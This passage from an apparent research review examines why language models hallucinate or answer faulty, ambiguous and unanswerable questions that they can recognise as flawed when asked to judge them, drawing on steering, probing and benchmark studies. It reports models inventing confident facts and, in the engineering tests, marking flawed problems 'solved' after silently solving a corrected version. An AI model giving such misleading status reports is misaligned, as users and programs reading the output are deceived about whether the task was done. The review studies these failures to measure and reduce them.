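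One latent was active mainly for unknown names of all four types, and another mainly for known ones. The first responded to "Michael Joordan" and the film "20 Angry Men", and the second responded to the real names. Adding the unknown-name direction to the small chat model's hidden states made it decline nearly all of 100 questions about unknown names, while removing that direction from its weights made it decline far fewer. Adding the known-name direction changed the refusal rate only slightly, but it made the model invent facts about a non-existent player called Wilson Brown.

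Steering also changed how the model looked up facts. To complete a fact about a person, later layers use attention, the operation that moves information between tokens, to draw on the hidden state at the end of the name. Adding the unknown-name direction weakened this attention even for known names. So the direction may affect how the model retrieves facts as well as whether it declines to answer.

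Ferrando and colleagues also asked the model whether it was sure it knew each person, film, city or song, and it leaned towards "yes" even for the unknown ones. GPT-4 found the fault in the F1 question when asked to look for one, but here asking directly would have missed much of the information in the hidden states.

The steering experiments added a direction about twice as large as the hidden state, which weakens their evidence. Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, tested the same latents at values they take on real questions. They paired a question about a known name with a similar one about an unknown name, copied the latent's value from the unknown-name question into the known-name one, and measured how much of the natural difference in abstention this reproduced. For example, if a model abstains on 70% of questions about unknown names and 20% of those about known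 names, and copying the value raises the 20% to 25%, it has reproduced a tenth of the difference.

The real fraction was small for both latents. Abstention rose substantially only when Che and Li pushed the unknown-name latent beyond its natural range. Their test can detect an effect, because a separately fitted refusal direction did change the model's behaviour at ordinary values.

A single latent may be the wrong unit to test, so they repeated the test with a direction, the difference between the average states for known and unknown names. In Llama 3.1 8B, copying the unknown-name value into questions about known names had a strong effect on abstention, but copying the known-name value into questions about unknown names had little effect. Gemma 2 2B showed the opposite pattern. We would expect removal to have a weak effect if several components carried the same information, because the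 others would remain.

Che and Li cite two other challenges from 2026. Galeone and colleagues found that the direction that detects invented names can differ from the one that steers refusal. Vicentino found that steering a single feature in a Qwen model did not improve calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy.

There is good evidence, from several models and several methods, that models carry information about which names are familiar. But it is still uncertain whether this information controls ordinary refusals in the way Anthropic's map suggests. Models also differ in how they respond to unfamiliar names. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) asked a panel of models about people and projects of varying prominence. Some of the models often declined to answer, and the rest always produced a confident biography.

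### Errors that look like correct recall

If a model has only the familiarity signal, it should get some warning about an unknown name and much less about a famous one. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* with 12,293 factual prompts based on Wikidata, a public database of facts. They divided the wrong answers into two types. One is an associated hallucination, such as completing "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago", where the model is probably drawing on a real link between Obama and Chicago. The other is an unassociated hallucination, such as saying that the unknown Brenda Johnston was born in Portland, where the name has little to do with the answer.

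To sort the errors, they blocked attention from the name to the rest of the prompt and measured how much the model's probabilities for the next token changed. They counted an error as an associated hallucination if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. Llama-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

They then trained classifiers to tell each type of error from correct answers. Three of these read the model's internals, while the other two signals were the probability the model gave its answer and the number of Wikipedia page views for the subject. The AUROCs were:

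| Signal | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state at the name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Hidden state at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Page views | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

An answer based on no knowledge of the subject is easy to detect, but one built on a learned association looks much like correct recall, and the model's confidence does not help to detect it.

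Part of this contrast comes from the sorting method. Cheang and colleagues defined associated hallucinations as errors that rely on the name as heavily as correct answers do, so a classifier that detects reliance on the name was bound to be poor at separating the two. Their other measurements depend less on this definition. For instance, disturbing the hidden states at the name or at the last token affected associated hallucinations and correct answers in similar ways. An AUROC of 0.69 is weak but above chance, so the last hidden state contains some information about whether an answer is hallucinated.

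Refusal training had the same problem. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama to decline 1,000 prompts that had produced unassociated hallucinations while still answering 1,000 it had got right. On new prompts, it declined 82% of those that had led to unassociated hallucinations. It declined 28% of those that had led to associated hallucinations and 29.5% of those it had answered correctly, so it did not distinguish between these two groups. Training on associated hallucinations instead raised the refusal rate for that type only to 33%.

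Associated hallucinations were a minority of the errors, about 16% in Llama, but were concentrated on popular subjects. They made up 14% of all answers about subjects in roughly the top third of the popularity scale, compared with 1% for the least popular subjects. The Karpathy answer looks like one of them, since a famous deep-learning paper is closely associated with a famous deep-learning researcher, though nobody has run the attention test on it.

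### Unanswerable questions with a separate fact quiz

All of Cheang and colleagues' prompts have correct answers. Tan, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *UAQFact*, applied the idea of checking for knowledge to unanswerable questions. They used Wikidata as a knowledge graph, a network of facts that link one thing to another, and combined true facts into 6,985 questions without a valid answer. They wrote the same number of answerable questions to match. The unanswerable ones are of three types:

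- Two conditions that nobody meets, such as having edited the *Enneads*, an ancient philosophical work, and acted in *The Sixth Sense*.
- An impossible date, such as asking which city Erfurt was twinned with from 1957 to 1962, when its first twinning began in 1971.
- A choice between two wrong answers, such as whether the Germanic nobleman Segestes belonged to the Mohawk or the Khamti people. He belonged to the Cherusci.

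In the last type, which makes up nearly half the set, only the right option is missing. A model could correctly reply "the Cherusci", but a scoring method that looks for words of refusal might not give it credit.

Tan and colleagues asked the questions directly, without options beyond those in the question itself, and then tested the underlying facts in a separate four-option quiz. For Erfurt, the quiz asked when the city was first twinned. These are some of the results:

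| Model and language | Declined unanswerable questions | Declined answerable questions | Passed fact quiz |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, English | 85.7% | 22.4% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4, Chinese | 63.9% | 29.3% | 83.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, English | 66.5% | 12.3% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, Chinese | 57.4% | 19.0% | 76.7% |
| Llama 3, English | 38.8% | 17.9% | 73.1% |

Tan and colleagues conclude that models store many of the facts but fail to use them. Their totals support this only for some models. GPT-4 in English failed to decline 14.3% of the unanswerable questions and failed 18.2% of the quiz, so it may have lacked the facts for every question it failed to decline. Llama 3 failed to decline 61.2% but failed only 26.9% of the quiz. Even if these failures overlapped as much as possible, there must be more than a quarter of the unanswerable questions that it failed to decline despite passing the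 quiz on them.

The comparison between languages is stronger evidence. GPT-4 did slightly better on the quiz in Chinese than in English, yet the gap between its refusal rates for unanswerable and answerable questions was only 35 points in Chinese, compared with 63 in English. Missing facts can't easily explain that difference. The model may have had more trouble understanding the combined questions in Chinese, or putting the facts together.

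Their summary score for the use of knowledge is less informative. It is 1/(1 + e^(−R/K)), where R is the gap between the two refusal rates and K is the quiz pass rate. A perfect model, with R and K both equal to 1, would score only 0.73, so GPT-4's 0.68 is not as low as it seems. Dividing by K also raises the scores of models that pass less of the quiz, which is why Gemini scored slightly higher than GPT-4 in English despite a smaller gap between its refusal rates.

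Tan and colleagues also put the relevant facts in the prompt. Llama 3's gap in English rose from 21 points to 75, the best result of any model. But in the added text they also broke the question into steps and, in their example, told the model to conclude that there was no answer if the two lists of people didn't overlap. Some of the improvement may come from that hint. The remaining failures are harder to blame on missing facts, since the prompt included them.

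### Facts known separately but not used together

A quiz on the facts is more useful if researchers match its results to the main test question by question. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* does this with Scientist QA, a set of 2,925 questions. In each one, the model sees the names of two similar scientists, a description that fits both and a fact that rules one out, and has to choose between them. The quiz separately tests whether the model knows that this fact excludes one scientist and is compatible with the other.

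Because these questions all have correct answers, the results bear only on the use of facts. These are four of the eight settings:

| Model and reasoning setting | Wrong choices | Knew both facts | Wrong when it knew both | Share of wrong choices where it knew both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 23.90% | 76.34% | 18.99% | 60.66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 6.22% | 86.26% | 2.62% | 36.26% |
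| GPT-5.2, high | 10.26% | 87.04% | 6.25% | 53.00% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, low | 2.50% | 97.13% | 2.01% | 78.08% |

The 60.66% corresponds to about 424 of Claude's 699 wrong choices. This share depends heavily on how much the model knows. Gemini's share is higher, at 78%, because Gemini knew both facts for nearly every question and so had few chances to make any other kind of error. A better measure of unused knowledge is how often the model chose wrongly when it knew both facts. For Claude with low reasoning, that was 19% of the time, compared with 40% when it missed at least one fact.

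More reasoning cut Claude's error rate from 19% to under 3%, which suggests that the model knew the facts but needed more steps to combine them. Supplying full profiles of both scientists helped even more, cutting errors at the low reasoning setting from 699 to 5. So Claude could compare the candidates well once the facts were in the prompt, but it had trouble retrieving the right fact itself when the two people were similar.

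The paper attributes the errors to associations between particular people and particular awards, jobs or fields, though it didn't measure how often these associations appear in the training data. A simple preference for familiar names does not explain the errors, because with low reasoning Claude chose wrongly on 17% of the questions where the wrong candidate was the more famous of the two, and on 34% of the others.

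Such errors are also hard to detect from the model's internal states. On Llama-3.1-8B's answers, three detectors that use these states had AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.66, close to Cheang and colleagues' figures for associated hallucinations. A detector that could check the answer against both full profiles reached 0.99.

### Confabulation and semantic illusion

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) propose names for the two problems. A confabulation is a confident wrong answer that persists however the question is worded, which suggests that the model lacks the fact or can't reach it. A semantic illusion is a confident wrong answer that some equivalent wording corrects. The second term comes from psychology. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people often answer "two", although they know the ark was Noah's.

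Kim and colleagues applied the test to Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B by varying the instructions and sampling settings and rewording ordinary trivia questions without adding hints. When the instructions asked only for an answer, 62% of the questions the models got wrong were semantic illusions and 36% were confabulations. In the remaining 2%, the model expressed uncertainty at least once and never answered correctly.

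The distinction predicts which errors are easy to fix. Seven methods based on uncertainty corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they flagged, but only 4% of the confabulations. Methods that supplied outside knowledge corrected more of the confabulations, about 20%. These results fit those on Scientist QA, where Claude improved greatly with more reasoning and no new information.

But one correct reply is weak evidence that a model has a fact. For the typical semantic illusion, Gemma answered only 17% of the rewordings correctly, and Llama 13%. A model with a one-in-ten chance of guessing an answer will get it right at least once in ten independent tries about 65% of the time. For the two-way choices in Scientist QA, guessing would succeed at least once in ten tries 99.9% of the time, so almost every error would count as a semantic illusion. The separate fact questions are better evidence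 there, although they aren't rewordings of the original question and so don't meet Kim and colleagues' definition.

The two terms also don't exactly match Cheang and colleagues' types. If a model said Obama was born in Chicago, the error would be a semantic illusion if another wording produced Honolulu, and a confabulation if none did. The attention test can't distinguish the two, because it measures whether the name influenced the answer, not whether the model also has the correct answer. The studies partly agree, though. Kim and colleagues found that methods based on internal states detected confabulations better than semantic illusions, as we would expect if many confabulations are guesses about subjects the model knows little about.

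The distinction is hardest to apply to unanswerable questions. When Kim and colleagues added an instruction to say "I don't know" if uncertain, confabulations fell from 36% to 4% of errors, and the expressed-uncertainty group grew from 2% to 32%. A question falls into that group if the model expresses uncertainty under any of the conditions and never gives the correct answer. An invented fact about Michael Batkin would therefore stop counting as a hallucination if a single rewording produced a reply expressing uncertainty about the name.

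One could instead count an objection to the question as the correct answer. GPT-4's answer of 0.874 to the F1 question would then be a semantic illusion if some neutral rewording made the model object to the figures. Asking whether the question has a problem isn't a neutral rewording, because it adds a hint, which the test doesn't allow.

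## Faulty and ambiguous questions: judged when asked, answered anyway

Two studies from 2026 had models both answer and judge the same questions. In each, the models objected to the questions far more often when judging them than when answering them. Ahn and colleagues call this difference the know-act gap. The name implies that a model recognises the fault while answering, which is only one possible explanation.

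### FaultyScience: one question, three prompts

Ahn and colleagues' March 2026 study uses a set of questions called FaultyScience. About 100 students in the researchers' courses supplied science questions with the kinds of error that people make naturally, such as a missing condition or a wrong premise. The researchers discarded questions that were not scientific or whose fault was obvious at a glance. Two trained annotators then independently decided whether each remaining question was impossible to answer as written.

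Both annotators called 2,610 questions faulty, and both rejected another 2,183 as unsuitable. They disagreed on the other 13,198, nearly three-quarters of the total. The test set includes only questions that both annotators called faulty, 1,000 in all, with 125 from each of eight disciplines. The disagreement shows how hard it is to tell a faulty question from a merely careless one, even for people looking for faults.

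Each model got the test questions under three prompts. The plain prompt only asked for an answer. The hint prompt added that if problems with the question prevented a valid answer, the model should state them. The judging prompt asked whether the question had an issue that prevented a valid answer, yes or no, and why. These are the shares of questions whose faults the models recognised:

| Model | Plain prompt | With a hint | Asked to judge |
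|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 10.8% | 40.1% | 95.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 14.0% | 24.5% | 90.8% |
| GPT-4 | 34.9% | 48.6% | 88.1% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 10.2% | 27.8% | 75.2% |

The hint gave the models permission to object, but Qwen2.5-72B still failed to object to six in ten questions, so a reluctance to object without permission can't fully explain the gap between judging and answering. The gap could still come from an encoding failure, because the judging prompt told the models to look for faults and the hint didn't. The judging prompt may also have made the models more likely to say yes regardless of the question.

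### Would the models have flagged sound questions too?

Ahn and colleagues report judging results only for faulty questions, so a model that always replied "yes" would have scored 100%. False alarms could explain the whole gap between judging and answering only if Qwen2.5-72B flagged about 84% of sound questions when judging, and GPT-4 about 53%. These figures assume that the models almost never object to sound questions when simply answering, which is true of most of the newer models discussed below. A much smaller Qwen model reached 78% in Wagner's test, so such high rates are possible. Some of the 95% may therefore reflect a tendency to call questions faulty whether or not they are, but only an extreme rate of false alarms would account for all of Qwen's gap.

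A "yes" also doesn't show that the model found the right fault. One garbled question asks about the uses of synclines, which it describes as the folded rock layers where geologists look for oil. When asked to judge the question, GPT-4 objected to the grammar but did not mention that oil usually collects in anticlines, which fold upwards, not synclines, which fold downwards. When asked to answer it, GPT-4 said that synclines are mainly important for finding oil and gas. GPT-4 may have missed the factual error both times, yet the two responses count as an example of the know-act gap.

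Models may be especially likely to miss errors that a question takes for granted. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) tested one model, Minerva-7B, on 25 facts, each with a matching falsehood worded in five ways. The model went wrong on 18 of the 25 facts when the question presupposed the falsehood, but made only 11 errors in 100 prompts across the other four wordings.

### What went wrong in GPT-4's answers

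Ahn and colleagues read 646 pairs of GPT-4 replies in which the model flagged a question when asked to judge it but answered it without objecting under the plain prompt. In about 35% of the pairs, GPT-4 did a calculation without checking whether the situation was possible. In one question, a set of mixed decks starts with 543 clubs, and Jake has 561 of those clubs in his hand, then returns 111. GPT-4 had to work out how many clubs are in the deck now.

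GPT-4 calculated 543 − 561 + 111 and answered 93. The first step leaves −18 clubs, but the final number is positive and looks normal. When asked to judge the question, GPT-4 pointed out that Jake was holding more clubs than there were. It also objected that a standard deck has only 13 clubs, which is true but irrelevant, since the question mentions several decks.

Other evidence suggests that models check less when they have numbers to work with. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (Madiraju, 2026) added invented premises to arithmetic problems. A question might ask for a total in dollars "given that Jones was born in Ohio", or given that Jones sells each item for $3. The original problem supports neither premise, but the second allows a calculation. The 2-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model called the question unanswerable 85% of the time with the useless premise and 55% with the usable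 one. For a 26-billion-parameter version, the figures were 91% and 79%.

This is weaker evidence of an error than the club-card question, because a user can reasonably say "suppose the price is $3", and a model that accepts the price can answer correctly. Madiraju acknowledges that the experiment shows that models are less likely to check when they have usable material, not that they fail a check they were told to make. A computable sum could have the same effect in the club-card question.

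In about 25% of the 646 pairs, GPT-4 answered the part of the question that made sense and ignored the rest, as it did with the question that equated quenching and tempering. In another 12%, it gave a helpful-sounding reply to a question that was too confused to answer. Ahn and colleagues put the reply about synclines in this group. They attribute these cases to a preference for being helpful over admitting that the question is flawed. But a model that hadn't detected the flaw would write much the same reply, so the reply alone can't show whether that preference caused it.

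The three patterns cover only about 72% of the pairs, and the pairs may not represent the test set. If all 646 pairs came from the 1,000 test questions, the percentages in the table would mean that GPT-4 objected under the plain prompt to 114 of the 119 questions it had accepted when asked to judge them. That is hard to believe, so the pairs probably include other questions or were scored differently.

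### Does the model need to choose a task first?

Ahn and colleagues attribute the gap to word-by-word generation. In their view, a model chooses its task and carries it out in the same stream of text, so it has no separate step for deciding whether to check the question or answer it. The comparison of prompts can't test this hypothesis, because all four models generate text this way.

Ahn and colleagues' training experiment comes closer to a test. They trained Qwen2.5-72B to open each reply with a marker meaning either "diagnose" or "answer", and then to write the matching kind of text. For each of 14,408 questions, they used Qwen's own reply to the judging prompt as the diagnosis and its reply to the plain prompt as the answer. They call this self-distillation and the resulting model DeIllusionLLM. Under the plain prompt, it recognised 67.8% of the faulty questions, up from 10.8%. A version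 trained on GPT's replies reached 42.7%.

Since no stronger model identified the faults in the questions for Qwen, the self-distilled version was probably making more use of an ability that Qwen already had. That supports part of the know-act account. But it doesn't show that Qwen was already detecting the faults as it answered before the training, because the training may have taught it to check for them.

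Nor does the result show that choosing a task first is what helped. Ahn and colleagues did not train a version on the same diagnoses without the markers. Their training also favours diagnosis whether or not a question is faulty. Each training question appears once with each marker, and the "answer" examples have a weight of 0.6. If p is the probability of the "diagnose" marker, the part of the training loss that depends on the marker is

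−log p − 0.6 log(1 − p),

which is lowest when p = 1/1.6, or 62.5%. The training set includes no questions chosen for being sound, so nothing in it teaches the model when to prefer the other marker.

The cost in accuracy on sound questions was small. On 187 questions about causation from the benchmark BBH, the self-distilled model scored 41.7%, compared with 42.8% for the original Qwen. On GPQA, a set of 448 difficult science questions, it scored 33.9%, compared with 34.2%. Accuracy doesn't show how often the model treated a sound question as suspect, however. Ahn and colleagues give that breakdown only for the version trained on GPT's replies:

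| Marker, then reply | FaultyScience | BBH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Diagnose", then a diagnosis | 51.7% | 5.4% | 0% |
| "Diagnose", then an answer | 2.4% | 26.7% | 19.9% |
| "Answer", then a diagnosis | 25.1% | 7.5% | 0% |
| "Answer", then an answer | 20.8% | 60.4% | 80.1% |

The model chose "diagnose" for 32% of the BBH questions and 20% of the GPQA questions, although those questions are sound. These mistakes did little harm because the model usually answered anyway. But the reply therefore often did not match the marker. On FaultyScience, about a third of the diagnoses came after an "answer" marker, and on GPQA every "diagnose" marker was followed by an ordinary answer. We would expect the reply to match the marker more often if an explicit choice of task were what closes the gap.

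The idea also did badly as a prompt alone, without training. Madiraju told the small Gemma model to label each question as one to answer, ask about or reject before responding. Accuracy on answerable questions fell from 61% to 39%, and correct rejections of contradictory questions fell from 30% to 5%. This test used one prompt on one small model, so it doesn't rule out better versions.

The scoring adds some uncertainty. A reply passed under the plain prompt only if it recognised the fault and did not then answer a corrected version. By this standard, some sensible replies count as errors. One multiple-choice question asks how many bits each hexadecimal digit needs and offers 1, 2 and 8. DeIllusionLLM replied "4", which is correct, but Ahn and colleagues list this among its mistakes. They also list a reply that openly assumed a 200,000-litre pool when asked how many swimming pools a giraffe's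 drinking water would fill. Another question asks how many electrons an atom has if its first two levels are full. The paper gives the answer as 8, but the correct answer is 10. Neither number is among the options, so the question is still faulty, but the error suggests that the labels need more checking.

### Ambiguous questions and false alarms

Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, ran a similar comparison that also included sound questions. They took 1,000 real search questions from AmbigQA, of which annotators had marked 575 as ambiguous and 425 as clear. "Who played Annie?" is ambiguous, for example, because the 1982, 1999 and 2014 films had different actresses. Ten models answered each question and, in a separate prompt, judged whether it was ambiguous.

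Most models flagged 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when judging, but they also flagged many of the clear ones. These are the results for six of the ten, with the differences calculated from the published figures:

| Model | Ambiguous flagged | Clear flagged | Difference | Asked for clarification when answering (ambiguous / clear) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 23.7 points | 0.3% / 0% |
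| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 18.4 points | 0.5% / 0% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 9.1 points | 0.5% / 0% |
| Claude Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 24.4 points | 2.3% / 0.2% |
| Claude Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 7.1 points | 4.9% / 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.5 points | 1.9% / 2.8% |

Models look much worse at recognising ambiguous questions once false alarms are counted. Qwen2.5-14B flagged 70% of the ambiguous questions but flagged clear ones almost as often, so it had almost no recognition to act on. Across all ten models, the flag rate averaged about 12 percentage points higher for ambiguous questions than for clear ones. GPT-4o flagged 65% of the AmbigQA questions that annotators had rewritten to spell out a single meaning.

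When answering ambiguous questions, the models almost never asked what the user meant, and they refused even less often. In most cases, they answered more than 95% of these questions. Claude Haiku asked for clarification most often, but it did so slightly more often for clear questions than for ambiguous ones. The models that were better at judging ambiguity still show a gap between judging and answering, but it is much smaller than the flagging rates suggest. Claude Sonnet distinguished ambiguous questions from clear ones by about 24 points when judging them and by two when answering them.

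Su and Cardie used GPT-5 nano to classify the replies, and its labels are inconsistent. For GPT-4.1 on clear questions, it labelled 99.5% of replies as containing an answer and none as containing a refusal or a request for clarification. So 99.5% should be in the answer-only category, but it put only 93.4% there. Even if all of these inconsistencies were missed requests for clarification, such requests would still be rare. More importantly, the categories don't separate replies that address only one meaning of a question from replies that address each meaning. A reply listing the three actresses who played Annie would count as an answer, though it handles the ambiguity well.

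In a further run with a setting labelled "refuse if ambiguous", GPT-4o's accuracy on ambiguous questions was 53.6%, almost the same as without the setting. If the model had refused every question it flagged when judging, its accuracy could not have exceeded about 20%. So it still answered many of the questions it had flagged, even with a setting meant to permit refusal.

### What retrieved passages change

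Su and Cardie repeated the tests with Wikipedia passages attached to each question. Accuracy rose from 54% to 67% on clear questions and from 46% to 55% on ambiguous ones, while requests for clarification became even rarer. Most models also flagged fewer questions when asked to judge them. Su and Cardie suggest that the passages act as a superficial cue that the question is answerable, and conclude that the passages do little to help models recognise ambiguity.

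The study's own figures point to a better result once we subtract false alarms. Most models flagged fewer clear questions as ambiguous, and this drop was usually larger than any drop for ambiguous questions. The difference between the rates at which models flagged ambiguous and clear questions grew for nine of the ten models, and its average rose from about 12 points to 21. For Claude Sonnet it reached 34 points, yet with passages the model asked for clarification on only 0.3% of the ambiguous questions and refused 1.6%. This is the study's strongest evidence for a gap between recognition and behaviour, because the models got better at telling ambiguous questions from clear ones while asking for clarification even less often.

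The labels may explain part of the improvement. AmbigQA counts a question as clear if it has a single interpretation in light of the retrieved passages, so a model without those passages may have good reason to see more than one. Some of the "ambiguous" labels are also debatable. Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is Not Ambiguity*, argue that a question is ambiguous only if its valid answers conflict under any single reading. A question about the location of the oldest bristlecone pine isn't ambiguous by this standard, because a peak, a state and a country can all be correct at once. They found 206 questions from the same source that earlier methods had flagged as ambiguous but they consider clear. A model may be right to answer one of these questions directly.

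The models are also old, mostly from 2023 to 2025. It is unclear which Claude models Su and Cardie used, because their text gives version 3.5 and one of their tables gives 4.5. More recent work gives little reason to expect better judgement from small open models. In *Detect Before You Disambiguate*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked three models of 4 to 27 billion parameters whether AmbigQA questions were ambiguous, with a passage attached, and scored the probability of "yes". The AUROCs were between 0.50 and 0.55, close to guessing, so a different threshold would not have made these judgements reliable.

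### Newer models on faulty questions with sound twins

In 2026, Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem*, supplied the control that FaultyScience lacks. They paired each flawed mechanics problem with a sound twin that differed in only one value or assumption. Models had to solve the problem and mark it "solved" or "cannot solve". In a second version, a warning told them to check for flaws, and the available marks were "solved" and "flawed". These are results for some of the models on 20 pairs of standard problems:

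| Model | Flawed rejected, no warning | Flawed rejected, warning | Sound rejected, warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 16 | 20 | 1 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 14 | 18 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 8 | 17 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5 | 16 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3 | 17 | 2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 7 | 15 | 8 |

Without a warning, none of these models rejected a sound problem. For most of them, false alarms explain little or none of the improvement after a warning. When warned, Claude Sonnet 5 went from rejecting a quarter of the flawed problems to rejecting four-fifths, and it still rejected no sound ones. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b rejected eight more flawed problems and eight more sound ones, so the warning only made it more likely to reject any problem. With 20 pairs, differences of two or three problems mean little, but the larger changes are convincing.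 The warned models still had to solve the problem, so the warning is not quite the same as FaultyScience's judging prompt.

Yang and Wang also wrote 30 harder pairs, each with a sound problem and a flawed one that was confirmed to be impossible by two independent methods. When given no warning, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol rejected all 30 flawed problems and none of the sound ones. Assuming that these models generate text word by word, as is usual, generating text this way is not enough to cause the know-act gap. However, the models reason before replying, which may let them decide on the task before writing an answer, so a weaker version of Ahn and colleagues' hypothesis could still be right.

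When the newer models failed to reject a flawed problem in the harder set, they had usually noticed the flaw. Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 together failed to reject 12 of 90 flawed problems. They described the flaw in all 12 replies, but in 11 they solved a corrected version and marked the original "solved". In one problem, the loads on a beam should lift its left end by 3.49 mm, but a gauge shows the end moving down by 2.84 mm. Fable 5.1 wrote that the reading was inconsistent, ignored it and returned the solution with the end lifted. Sonnet 5, an older model, took the reading as confirmation that the end had stayed down.

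AI graders classified these replies without a human check, but numerical comparisons confirmed that the 11 answers fit corrected versions of the problems. An engineer would learn of the fault from the full reply, but a program that read only the status would miss it. FaultyScience would count all 11 as failures under the plain prompt, so a low score there may include replies in which the model stated the fault.

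Changing the available marks had a large effect even without an instruction to check. In a later run, Yang and Wang replaced "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asked for the type of defect and a reason. Opus 5 then rejected all 30 flawed problems, up from 12, and Opus 4.8 rejected all 30, up from 9. For models that already mention the flaw, the new field may only provide a better way to report it. But most of Opus 4.8's earlier misses had not mentioned a flaw, so the field probably prompted some checking too. The change also reduced the number of sound twins solved, from 24 to 19 for Opus 4.8 and from 29 to 25 for Sonnet 5.5.

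Other tests show that 2026 models still often fail on less technical flawed questions. *RPCBench* (Chen, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested 11 models on 4,623 flawed requests for recommendations, such as a request for a large-print book when the catalogue doesn't list font sizes. On average, the models detected 52% of the flaws unprompted, and GPT-5.5 detected 60%. When they detected a flaw, they usually identified its cause and responded sensibly, so most failures occurred at or before detection. Arena, a platform that compares AI models, reports results for 100 questions that use real technical terms in nonsensical ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly rejected 91% of them, GPT-5.4 rejected 48% and GPT-4o mini 2%. The test had no matching sound questions for comparison, and Sonnet 4.6 was one of the three graders, but such large differences suggest that training matters a great deal.

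Results from a single run can also be misleading. In its first three runs without a warning, Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of Yang and Wang's 30 harder flawed problems. In a later run with the same prompts and reported model version, it rejected only 12, though it still solved 28 of the sound versions. Yang and Wang couldn't tell whether Anthropic had changed the model under the same name or whether its behaviour varies that much.

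## Passages that lack the answer: what hidden states reveal

Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, gave language models a passage and a question that the passage didn't answer. The models usually answered anyway, but a linear probe could often detect from their hidden states that the question was unanswerable. Missing facts can't explain these failures, because the models only had to compare the question with the passage, and both were in the prompt.

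The questions came from three datasets. In SQuAD 2.0, people wrote questions that a Wikipedia paragraph seems likely to answer but doesn't. Natural Questions (NQ) consists of real Google searches. Slobodkin and colleagues made some of these unanswerable by pairing them with a similar paragraph from the right article, one that annotators had not marked as containing the answer. MuSiQue questions need facts from several paragraphs, and in the unanswerable ones a similar paragraph replaces at least one of these.

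Each model answered the questions under a plain prompt and under one with a hint. For two of the datasets, the hint told the model to reply "unanswerable" if the passage didn't contain the answer. Slobodkin and colleagues then trained probes on the last layer's hidden state at the first token of the reply, using 800 labelled questions per dataset. These are the F1 scores for identifying unanswerable questions, for two of the three models. The last column, calculated from the size of each test set, is the score for calling every question unanswerable.

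| Model and dataset | Replies, plain | Replies, hint | Probe, plain | Probe, hint | Flag everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5 (11B), SQuAD 2.0 | 37.3 | 91.5 | 89.9 | 89.4 | 66.7 |
| Flan-T5 (11B), NQ | 5.7 | 85.6 | 86.1 | 86.2 | 81.6 |
| Flan-T5 (11B), MuSiQue | 8.2 | 74.7 | 77.5 | 77.3 | 57.4 |
| OPT-IML (30B), SQuAD 2.0 | 43.9 | 85.4 | 82.8 | 83.9 | 66.7 |
| OPT-IML (30B), NQ | 21.8 | 85.3 | 85.5 | 86.2 | 81.6 |
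| OPT-IML (30B), MuSiQue | 17.1 | 54.1 | 75.5 | 84.9 | 57.4 |

The NQ scores are less impressive than they look, because 69% of the NQ test questions are unanswerable and flagging every question would score 82. On the other two datasets, the probes did much better than flagging every question would. Flan-T5's F1 of 5.7 on NQ under the plain prompt means that it abstained on only about 3% of the unanswerable questions, so its probe flagged many questions that the model went on to answer.

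The hint raised the F1 of the replies by as much as 80 points but, with one exception, barely changed the probe scores. This is good evidence of a routing failure, because if the hint had worked by making the models check the passage for the first time, the probe scores should have risen too. The hint also brought Flan-T5's replies up to about the level of its probe, so little of what the probe detected was still missing from the replies. However, exact-match accuracy on answerable questions fell by about five points on average with the hint.

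The evidence that the probes detect answerability itself is weaker. As a control, Slobodkin and colleagues trained probes on the models' first layer, where F1 never exceeded 48.4. But at that layer, the state for the first reply token contains almost nothing about the question or the passage, so this control can't rule out that the main probes rely on wording. Probes trained on one dataset also worked on the others, though less well. They therefore probably don't rely on a quirk of one dataset, but they could still rely on a shallow cue that the datasets share, such as how many of the question's words appear in the passage.

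To find out whether the models used this information, Slobodkin and colleagues erased it from Flan-UL2, their third model. They changed the last-layer state as little as possible while ensuring that no linear probe could separate the two groups of SQuAD questions. The F1 score of the model's abstentions fell from 50.1 to 31.2, which suggests that the model relied partly on the erased information when it abstained. But the edit also cut exact-match accuracy on answerable questions from 87.1% to 82.0%, and Slobodkin and colleagues did not compare it with erasing an unrelated property. The model chooses a word just after the last layer, so the edit may have removed the decision to write "unanswerable" rather than the recognition that the question could not be answered.

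### A direction from two averages

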